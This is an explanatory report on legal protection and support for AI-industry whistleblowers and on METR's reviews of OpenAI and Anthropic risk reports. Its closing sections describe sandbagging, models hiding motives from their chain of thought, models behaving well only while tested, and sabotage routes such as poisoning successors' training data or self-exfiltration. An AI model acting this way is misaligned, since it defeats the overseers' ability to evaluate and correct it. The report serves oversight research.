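Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which the litigator Tyler Whitmer founded in 2024, makes grants towards the legal costs of whistleblowing about AI safety. Its lawyers also give free privileged advice. According to AIWI's *LASST*, its grant fund covers legal issues in the United States and is open to current and former employees, contractors, and people who support a whistleblower, such as journalists and relatives. The entry *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* in the Civic Tech Field Guide, a third-party directory, marked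 the fund "Inactive" in April 2026, but AIWI was still listing it in July, so applicants may want to confirm that it is still making grants.

AIWI also refers people to The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers. The network advises insiders to find a lawyer and other support as early as possible, even if they plan to stay anonymous. AIWI's *Get help with your legal fees* lists three organisations whose programmes offer grants, free lawyers, psychological support and help with the media. None of them will support the disclosure of illegally obtained information, including anything obtained by hacking or by tricking people into giving access. An employee who has already copied files should therefore ask a lawyer about their legal position before offering the files to anyone.

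### Checking a claim without exposing its source

Third Opinion does not check whether an employee's story is true, and does not need to, because its experts answer a general question and do not accuse anyone. An organisation that wants to act on a warning has to check it, preferably without asking for the source's name or alerting the company.

Psst worked on this problem with the Applied Social Media Lab (ASML) at Harvard. Ordinary ways to prove where someone works, such as logging in through an existing account or sending an email, reveal more than the person's employer. The lab designed a check in which the source reveals only enough to verify their employment.

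The next part of the design is an "information escrow". As ASML describes it, the system verifies that the person submitting a report is an insider, then keeps the report encrypted until enough people have submitted one about the same company and subject.

Psst says its legal team currently matches deposits by hand, under legal privilege, so depositors are trusting Psst's lawyers as well as the encryption.

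Matching is meant to reassure whistleblowers as well as strengthen their evidence. Gibson told TIME that if one tech worker is concerned, others probably are too, "but nobody wants to be first". *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) reports that Psst connects people with similar complaints, who can then go together to a journalist, a regulator or a member of Congress.

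Two matching reports are stronger evidence than one, but both may come from the same conversation. Proof of employment doesn't show that someone saw the test they describe. It also wouldn't stop a company from asking a loyal employee to deposit a false complaint and wait to meet the others, so Psst's lawyers have to be careful about whom they introduce. If only one or two people know about a problem, a match may never come, and they have to choose between waiting and asking for advice alone.

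Documents and outside witnesses can corroborate an anonymous claim in ways that matching cannot. In August 2025, Reuters published details of an internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it, so readers no longer had to rely on the anonymous source. In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut safety tests of its main models from months to days, and had run tests on earlier versions of models than the ones it released. AIWI notes that METR corroborated the account. An evaluator with authorised access can sometimes support an insider's claim from its own experience, without knowing who the insider is.

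### AIWI's collection of cases

Both stories appear in a collection of whistleblowing cases that AIWI built with the nonprofit Blueprint for Free Speech. AIWI found more than 70 cases at AI and technology companies, and by March 2026 it had published 22 about AI safety or frontier developers. Six involve named whistleblowers, and the other 16 are based mainly on anonymous sources.

AIWI worked from news reports, official records and other public documents. It asked the named whistleblowers to comment on their own cases, though not all replied. It did not ask the companies for comment.

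The named cases are those of Daniel Kokotajlo and his fellow signatories of the Right to Warn letter, Frances Haugen at Facebook, Timnit Gebru and Jack Poulson at Google, Shane Jones at Microsoft and Lukasz Krupski at Tesla. AIWI says four of the six complained internally before going outside the company. It also says that every case had some effect on the company and that two, Kokotajlo's and Haugen's, significantly influenced new laws. Elsewhere, however, it says Kokotajlo's direct effect on legislation is unknown.

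Three of the six later founded organisations. Jones still works at Microsoft, and Krupski remains unemployed despite winning two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation. Half are known to have had legal support, though AIWI thinks the true number is probably higher.

These figures don't show an employee's odds, because the collection is likely to be missing complaints that companies ignored or quietly fixed, which rarely become famous. AIWI also counts increased public or regulatory scrutiny as an effect on the company, and almost anyone well known enough to be in the collection will have caused some.

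The anonymous cases have a similar problem, because AIWI took them from the press, and people who were satisfied with their company's safety work had little reason to talk to reporters. AIWI selected 30 cases from March 2025 to February 2026 and judged that 16 were related to AI safety. Its findings from the cases may still all be true. They include cuts to companies' safety work, failures to protect children at more than one company, and military or government use that was moving faster than internal oversight.

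AIWI's definition of a case is also loose. One case, a story about Anthropic, came from six people, including Pentagon officials. Another, about OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics, relies largely on named leaders of nonprofits. A third concerns slow progress on data centres. AIWI attributes six cases to OpenAI and five to xAI in its summary, but its list contains seven and six.

AIWI says that anonymous disclosures in a single year outnumbered the named cases it documented across nearly a decade. It found the two groups in different ways, so the comparison doesn't show that insiders have become more likely to hide their names. The collection is more useful for showing employees what others tried and what they lost as a result.

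### The campaign to publish whistleblowing policies

Most employees will probably take a concern to their own company first, and it helps to know how the company will handle it. In interviews for AIWI's *AI Companies*, many current and former staff did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One said it felt uncomfortable even to ask about it.

On 30 July 2025, AIWI and more than 30 organisations and experts called on AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) names OpenAI as the only frontier company that had done so. The campaign asks every company to publish its full policy, which AIWI calls Level 1. At Level 2, a company also publishes evidence of how well its system works, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and how many people complained of retaliation.

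Not everyone welcomed this. One company, which The Information does not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

The table shows what the companies had published by late January 2026, except for Mistral, whose entry dates from December 2025. The scores, out of 10, come from the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) and predate Anthropic's publication and OpenAI's latest revision.

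| Company | Whistleblowing policy | Quality score, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published in October 2024, expanded in January 2026 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic | Partly published in December 2025 | 4.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Not published in full | 4.9 (for Google) |
| Meta | Not published in full | 2.2 |
| xAI | Not published in full | 1.0 |
| Mistral | Not published in full | Not scored |

Google had the highest score even though it had not published its full policy. The institute gave Meta a score of 8 for how easily people could find its policy, although AIWI counts that policy as unpublished. The two groups seem to disagree about how much a company has to make public.

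Anthropic's document covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous models. Other misconduct falls under policies Anthropic has not published. Staff can report anonymously, and the reports go to the executive in charge of the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. AIWI thinks the channel may also be open to outside evaluators. If so, an evaluator that saw a breach could report it without breaking its confidentiality agreement, though the report would still go to Anthropic.

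OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy grew from three pages to 13. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the policy now treats AI safety as a separate category, with examples such as gaps in adversarial testing. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days, so an employee can better tell when silence means something has gone wrong. AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. Employees still have no stated way to appeal if the company dismisses a concern.

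It is unclear how much of this the campaign achieved. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising its policy when AIWI's comments arrived. AIWI credits Anthropic with being the first to publish its policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal, but the Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes that the EU's code of practice for AI already listed publishing such a policy as an example of a healthy risk culture.

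No company in AIWI's ratings had reached Level 2. Anthropic had come closest by committing to monitor its system and by informally sharing some information about its use during a review with METR.

AIWI has not published comparable figures for Third Opinion, so nobody outside the service knows how many people have asked a question, got a useful answer or gone on to a lawyer. Deleting conversations makes it difficult to keep detailed records, and publishing small numbers might help a company identify users. A rounded yearly total would carry little of that risk and show whether insiders are using Third Opinion at all.

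## 2025 and 2026: which disclosures the law protects

Third Opinion protects employees from legal trouble mainly by keeping confidential information out of their questions. Employees who want to share the information itself need legal protection, and whistleblower laws usually protect disclosures only to certain recipients, which in the United States are mostly officials and superiors. Neither California's new AI law nor the main bill in Congress would protect an employee who gives a company's secrets to an independent safety group, though EU law sometimes can.

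### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives special whistleblower protection only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a death caused by loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities is probably covered, but an engineer who keeps the training computers running may not be, however much they see. The definition doesn't mention contractors.

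A covered employee can report a violation of the act's transparency rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists. The transparency rules require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

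The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, requiring that a single incident threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

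This leaves out a lot. Bullock and Arnold imagine a model that can plan devastating cyberattacks, but the damage they describe is tens of millions of dollars, far below the threshold. If a human hacker directs the attack, it may also fail the requirement that the model act without human oversight. An employee might still be able to report that the company misdescribed its tests, but the ban on false statements is itself mostly about catastrophic risk.

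Under SB 53, the employee can tell California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list doesn't include nonprofits, journalists or lawyers. It also omits the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives companies' own incident reports. An employee relying on SB 53 therefore has reason to write to the attorney general instead.

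Within those limits, the protection is fairly strong. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

SB 53 leaves in place an older law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, that also covers employees outside the safety teams. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Whistleblower Protections Comments* that this law protects any employee in the state who reports a violation of law to a government agency or inside the company. Because SB 53 made certain false safety statements illegal, section 1102.5 now protects an ordinary engineer who reports one. It still doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law.

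An outside group is unlikely to learn what an employee has reported. The attorney general may pass reports to the governor, legislators and other government bodies, but the reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary. Any member of the public, including a nonprofit, can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but a nonprofit's report does not protect the employee who told it about the incident.

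### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792, 2025) would cover far more people and dangers. It would protect current and former employees and contractors, whatever their job, when they report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

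*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that this standard suits AI better than California's, because federal whistleblower law has used it for decades and courts have not required an imminent catastrophe. The paper is right about the threshold, but its comparison leaves out the reports of legal violations that SB 53 also protects. Its example is a hypothetical employee who foresaw the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and warned the government. Under the bill's wording, that employee's protection might depend on whether OpenAI had already had a chance to deal with the danger, because the bill protects reports of a failure to respond to a danger, not reports of the danger alone. The employee would need only a reasonable belief that OpenAI had failed to respond.

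State law is a poor substitute at present. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (*Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, 2025) are less hopeful than the lawyer Stephen Kohn about the states' "public policy" exceptions, because courts have required whistleblowers to identify a specific statute that was violated. However, New York and Illinois protect some reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law.

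The bill would protect disclosures to regulators, law enforcement agencies, members and committees of Congress, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. Bullock and Arnold noted that it leaves out watchdogs and the media. It would therefore protect an engineer who gave a test result to any member of Congress, even one with no technical staff, but not an engineer who gave it to the researchers that member would probably ask for advice.

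A whistleblower who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to a federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. This time limit is valuable because the department's investigations can take much longer. Wilson and colleagues report that its investigation into the treatment of John Barnett, a whistleblower at Boeing, took nearly four years. Whistleblowers who won would get their jobs back with double back pay, and employees could not sign these rights away in an employment contract.

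The bill is not yet law. Senator Charles Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, and the Senate referred it to committee the same day. A year later, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 still listed the referral as the bill's latest action. But by then 22 groups had urged the chairman of the committee holding the bill to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

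In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill has support in both parties, but if it did not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it would lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress.

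Congress could also weaken California's protections. A draft House bill released in June 2026 combined whistleblower protections with a three-year block on state laws about how developers build models, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Its sponsors later split it up. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, cites a sponsor's office as saying that one of the pieces, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If that included SB 53's whistleblower section, employees would be less protected unless federal law gave them an equivalent protection.

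### The EU directive

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended it to breaches of that act. The directive covers contractors, trainees and former staff as well as employees. They need only a reasonable suspicion that a breach has happened or is very likely to happen.

The directive protects reports of breaches, not of dangers as such. This limit matters less in Europe because the AI Act regulates some of the dangers directly. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. An employee who sees a company skip a necessary test may therefore have a breach to report.

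Employees can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority, including EU bodies such as the European AI Office. They can also make a "public disclosure" and keep their protection if at least one of these conditions holds:

- They reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. An authority normally has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.
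- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or had little prospect of success, for example because the authority might be colluding with the company or someone might destroy evidence.

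Sending a file privately to a research group may not count as a public disclosure. The directive defines the term as making information available "in the public domain", but its introductory recitals, which help courts interpret the rules without being rules themselves, list civil society organisations among the places where people do this. A court could accept either a strict or a broad reading. On the strict reading, an employee who met one of the conditions would be safer posting a test result online than giving it confidentially to experts who might have talked them out of posting it. That strange outcome is a good reason to prefer the broad reading, but an employee who relied on it would be risking their career.

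When the conditions are met, the protection is broader than under the American laws. The employee is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. If the employer then punishes them, the employer has to justify the punishment.

EU countries implement the directive through their own national laws, which differ in their details. An engineer in Paris can use the French law, but one employed in San Francisco probably can't rely on any of these laws against an American employer, even if the model is on sale in France.

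### Trade secrets

A law against retaliation limits what a company can do as an employer, but the company may still sue over the disclosure of a trade secret. American employees have separate protection under section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code, which Congress added in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It gives people immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose the secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or if they disclose it in a court filing made under seal.

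A research group is neither an official nor an attorney, so an employee who gives it information does not gain immunity. There are two possible ways around this, both weak. The statute allows disclosure to an official "directly or indirectly", so an employee might argue that the group was only passing the information on. That would be hard to maintain if the group also studied the material for its own research or published from it. An employee might instead give the information to a lawyer on the group's staff. The lawyer qualifies, but the immunity provision doesn't mention the group's researchers.

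The immunity has gaps even when the disclosure is to an official. It requires a suspected violation of law, so it may not cover a report about a danger that breaks no law, the kind of report S.1792 was written to protect. That bill protects only a "lawful act", and a company could argue that an employee who revealed trade secrets outside the immunity had not acted lawfully. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to everything the bill makes reportable. The immunity also covers only liability under trade-secret law. It does not mention breach-of-contract claims, and it does not excuse breaking into a computer to get the evidence.

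Some of the information that worries employees may not be a trade secret. Wilson and colleagues distinguish a company's safety process, which might give it an advantage over competitors, from the results, which might not. A rival would learn much less from the statement "The model helped to design a pathogen" than from the prompts and training methods that got it to do so. Leaving out the methods reduces the risk of a trade-secret claim, but the result is probably still confidential under the employment contract.

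### One test result sent to three recipients

Suppose Priya, the invented engineer who doubted her company's published cyber tests, learns that another team did test the finished model. The model broke into a simulated electricity network without human help in 30 of 50 attempts. The company's public report still describes the risk as low. Priya works on training infrastructure in California and has no safety duties. She sends the unpublished result to the state attorney general, then to a lawyer, and a month later to a research nonprofit.

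| Law | Regulator | Lawyer | Research nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not protected, because of her job; a safety tester would be | Not listed | Not listed |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Protected, if she reasonably believes the company broke the law | Not listed | Not listed |
| S.1792, if Congress passes it | Protected | Not listed | Not listed |
| EU directive, if she worked in the EU and told an EU authority | Protected, if she suspects a breach of the AI Act | Separate rules on legal confidentiality apply | Protected only if it counts as a public disclosure and meets a condition |
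| Trade-secret immunity | Immune, if she acts in confidence and solely to report a suspected violation | Immune on the same terms | Not immune |

Her report to the attorney general is well protected because she can cite a specific law, SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company had published nothing about cyber risk, she would have to find another violation, such as a failure to follow its safety framework.

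The employment laws don't mention lawyers because someone who asks for legal advice is not yet reporting anything, and legal privilege already covers the conversation. The trade-secret immunity has to mention them because Priya would be giving her lawyer a document that belongs to the company.

The third disclosure can damage the protection Priya gained from the first. If the company fires her, she will argue that it did so because she wrote to the attorney general. The company will answer that it fired her for sending confidential files to the nonprofit, and that it would have fired anyone for that. The company would have to prove this to a high standard, but Priya has given it a much better argument. Writing to the attorney general first helps her a little, because that office has a dated record from before the dispute, but it would not make her message to the nonprofit a protected report.

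If she worked in Paris and had written to a European authority, a month would usually be too soon to claim that nobody had acted, so she would have to rely on imminent danger or on good reasons to distrust the authority. In California, she would do better to ask her lawyer to consult an expert at the nonprofit and decide what the expert needs to see.

### What the nonprofit risks

Under federal law, a group can misappropriate a trade secret just by acquiring it, if it knows or has reason to know that the source used improper means. Improper means include breaking a duty of secrecy and persuading someone else to break one. A group that asks Priya for the full test record is therefore at greater legal risk than one that receives it unasked. Using or publishing the secret can also create liability. A court can order the group to stop, award damages, and double them for wilful and malicious conduct.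 The whistleblower immunity protects individuals who disclose a secret but has no provision for organisations that receive one.

The group would have defences. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the US Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a matter of public concern, because he played no part in the recording. A nonprofit that published a dangerous test result might rely on the same principle, though it would have a weaker case if it had encouraged the leak or published technical details the public had no need to know. EU trade-secret law expressly exempts revealing wrongdoing in the public interest, which can protect the recipient as well as the source.

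A group may also have to hand over files in a lawsuit it is not part of. In American federal cases, a lawyer for either side can send the group a subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony, without first asking a judge. If the group objects in writing, the lawyer must ask the court to enforce the demand. This protects groups that can afford to hire a lawyer quickly. Once a subpoena arrives, the group must not delete anything it covers, so a policy of deleting old conversations helps only if the group already follows it.

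OpenAI used such subpoenas against several nonprofit critics in 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small advocacy group that had campaigned for SB 53, said a sheriff's deputy served him with one at his home in August. He said it demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI wanted to know about every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

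Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop the restructuring. He said OpenAI wanted to know who funded its critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk, a competitor. He also said using a deputy to deliver legal papers was routine. Calvin answered that Musk did not fund Encode and that messages about SB 53 had nothing to do with Musk's lawsuit. Johnston also denied any link with Musk. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on "mission alignment", publicly criticised the subpoenas.

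OpenAI had a plausible reason to ask about Musk's money, but that reason does not easily justify asking for a lobbyist's messages about a state bill or a list of former employees who had talked to a watchdog. Encode objected in writing and refused to hand over the documents. Calvin said in October that OpenAI had not replied. Johnston said that insurers had since declined to cover his group, so a subpoena can harm its recipient even if nobody enforces it.

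A former employee who had written to either group under their own name would have depended on that group's willingness to resist. Journalists have more protection. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court stopped Apple from using subpoenas to find out who had leaked its product plans to two websites, because it regarded the sites as news publishers. A safety group that regularly publishes reports could claim similar treatment, but one that mainly does contract work for AI companies would have a weaker claim.

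### Should the law name nonprofits?

Lawmakers could list qualified nonprofits as protected recipients, alongside regulators and Congress. This would create the outside channel that *Right to Warn* called for. The UK's whistleblower law is a precedent, since it lets ministers name "prescribed persons" to receive disclosures. Most are regulators, but the list includes a children's charity, the NSPCC, for concerns about child welfare.

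The best reason to protect disclosures to independent evaluators is their expertise. Wilson and colleagues mention a lack of qualified technical staff in government agencies and poor trust between Washington and Silicon Valley. They quote an employee who knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have broken a confidentiality agreement. An official who receives Priya's test result may have to look for someone who can interpret it. Independent evaluators could interpret it in an afternoon, but Priya is not free to send it to them.

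The government may also be part of the problem an employee wants to report. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. An employee worried about how one agency uses a model might reasonably prefer not to report that concern to another agency.

Supporters of an officials-only rule worry most about trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold warn that too broad a law might let disgruntled employees take valuable technical secrets to competitors, and they think S.1792 sensibly limits who can receive reports about danger. Disclosure to a nonprofit carries a similar risk because its staff may soon work for a competitor. A foreign intelligence service may also find a nonprofit easier to break into than a well-run government office, though some government offices are poorly run.

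Officials who receive a warning can also demand documents, question witnesses and impose penalties, while a nonprofit that receives a leaked file can mostly write about it or pass it on. Legislators can question an attorney general who ignores a serious report, but a nonprofit answers to its board and donors, who may never learn that the report existed. Bullock and Arnold would rather the government build a secure hotline or office for AI disclosures, with procedures for acting on what it receives.

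Gibson of Psst and Koch of AIWI helped write *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*. The paper recommended protecting disclosures made internally or to the government, and letting employees share possible trade secrets only with oversight bodies, even though Gibson and Koch had some interest in a wider list of recipients. The recommendations may have reflected a judgement about what Congress would accept, but they still suggest that people who want employees to have outside help can consider such limited protection a reasonable first step.

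The security and accountability arguments are strong against letting employees send any file to any nonprofit, but weaker against letting them disclose to a short list of groups that meet a security standard, may use a disclosure only to assess the danger, and must pass serious cases to a named official within a fixed time. The official would get a warning that someone competent had already checked, and the employee could consult an expert without giving up legal protection. A legislature would still have to decide who adds groups to the list, who removes them, and whether to admit any that depend on developers for access.

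## August 2025 to May 2026: reviewing companies' own risk reports

Because the law protects few disclosures to nonprofits, outside safety groups depend heavily on what developers choose to tell them. A developer has an interest in making its models look safe, and may also be mistaken about them, so the groups need ways to check its claims. METR tried several such checks between August 2025 and May 2026, first with OpenAI and then with Anthropic.

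### The assurance checklist

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. It was mainly worried about AI systems that could speed up AI research enormously or survive without human help, the ability it had looked for in GPT-4. METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that the model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. It concluded that modest further development of such models was unlikely to create either danger.

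METR could not reach this conclusion from test scores alone. A model may score low because it is weak, because it did badly on purpose (known as sandbagging), or because the testers lacked a tool that the developer's staff use every day. METR looked for sandbagging in GPT-5's chain of thought. This check would prove little if OpenAI had penalised the model for suspicious thoughts during training, because a model can learn to stop writing such thoughts down without changing what it does. Someone who sees only the finished model can't easily tell whether this has happened.

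METR therefore wrote an "assurance checklist", a list of statements for OpenAI to confirm. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made the group more confident that its results were not misleading. METR later gave Anthropic a similar checklist of ten assumptions and published the wording. These are some of them, slightly simplified:

- The developer did not train the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability.
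- METR knows about any surprising feature that would make the model much more capable, such as a scratchpad shared by many copies.
- The model does not do enough computation between visible words to reason about something as complex as sandbagging.
- The developer knows of no reason why the chain of thought would look misleadingly innocent, and did not penalise the model for writing about deception or cheating.
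- Nobody has seen the model play dumb at any point in training, and the developer ran monitoring that should have caught it.
- METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance that the developer has seen internally.

An employee can tell METR in one sentence something it might never discover by testing, but METR usually cannot verify that what the employee says is true.

OpenAI reviewed the GPT-5 text before METR published it. METR's Lucas Sato said in an online discussion that the redactions removed details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR gave OpenAI on 1 August. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public text "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

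METR gave a fuller version of this warning in November 2025, when it evaluated another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. The informal understanding was that OpenAI would check only for secrets, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of OpenAI's review. However, METR's findings were reassuring, so OpenAI had little reason to go beyond checking for secrets.

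This time METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers and wrote that it had not independently verified them. It had sent the checklist on 5 November and received answers to the most critical parts five days later. On 12 November OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version METR was testing, and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report two days later. METR might well have published misleading results if OpenAI had missed the bug or kept quiet about it.

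OpenAI's information also helped METR estimate how far the company's internal models might be ahead of its public ones, which METR needed for its forecast. METR had assumed a lead of 60 days. OpenAI then shared confidential information that let METR set an upper limit on the lead with more confidence, though readers cannot check whether the information justified that confidence.

The approval requirement lasted. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol the following June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff still had to approve the text.

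### Anthropic's pilot sabotage report

Anthropic tried a different arrangement, writing the case for its models' safety itself and asking METR to criticise it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would act against their developers' intentions in a way that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for obligations it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The report considered nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model hiding flaws in code, poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself outside the company.

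According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by one of its own teams, and sample data from earlier tests of Claude Opus 4's behaviour. Anthropic also shared the internal evidence behind its decision that the model had not crossed an important danger threshold, and let METR ask Apollo Research what Apollo had seen while testing an early version of the model.

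METR tried to make Anthropic's checklist answers harder to fake. It asked the company to let employees read the answers, since someone who had worked on the training might spot an error. It also asked to interview employees who had not read them, to see whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact both volunteers and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

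Asking for more detail worked better. Anthropic had answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked about this, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic probably made an honest mistake, since it looked for evidence against its own answer and reported it. But if METR had accepted the checklist as it stood, it would have relied on a doubtful answer.

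The correction mattered because METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but thought that deciding to conceal a bad motive might not be a complex task. The model could have learned in training to leave such motives out of its chain of thought more or less automatically, and Anthropic's tests might not have revealed this.

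METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report, and that it had received no reports of sabotage-related breaches of its scaling policy. However, an employee who had gone to a lawyer or to AIWI instead would not appear in Anthropic's records.

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had fairly balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether any removed passage mattered to METR's disagreements. The redactions were fairly small and covered topics such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ from one generation to the next. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers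 could be confident that the company had not silently cut anything else.

The only redactions METR considered important to its assessment concerned how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public note that it had shared with METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for improvements in algorithms. METR says it could not directly verify the estimate.

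In the end METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Some of the published issues were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more of the original issues than the difference in totals, partly by changing its report and partly by explaining things to METR. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and made no changes to it.

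METR acknowledged when it announced the review that it had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game them. The assumption was reasonable for a voluntary exercise in which Anthropic had invited criticism and then corrected itself, but it would be much less reasonable if a company needed a favourable review before it could release a model.

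### Criticising a case and building one

For GPT-5, METR chose which dangers to study, ran the tests and drew its own conclusion, relying on OpenAI's answers for what it could not observe. For the sabotage report, it judged whether Anthropic's evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion.

Criticising a company's case has advantages. The company knows far more than any outsider about its training and safeguards, and by writing its argument down it commits to particular claims that others can challenge. METR could say exactly which step it doubted and how much the conclusion depended on that step.

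The disadvantage is that the company decides what the argument is about. A reviewer may notice a missing assumption but can more easily overlook a danger the company never mentioned. Showing that an argument is bad also doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Determining whether the model is dangerous requires other evidence.

METR said it would also like outside groups to make their own assessments, perhaps of different dangers, and it made one itself in its four-company report the next year. An independent assessment still needs much of the same non-public information, so a developer that lied to a reviewer could also mislead a group making its own assessment.

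### The Opus 4.6 sabotage report

On 11 February 2026, Anthropic sent METR a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points and returned a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic then revised its report. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions on 12 March, so that readers could see what had changed.

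In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was less convinced by some of the steps in the argument. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. METR marked itself "Uncertain" on this, partly because the model might recognise an artificial test and behave well until it was over.

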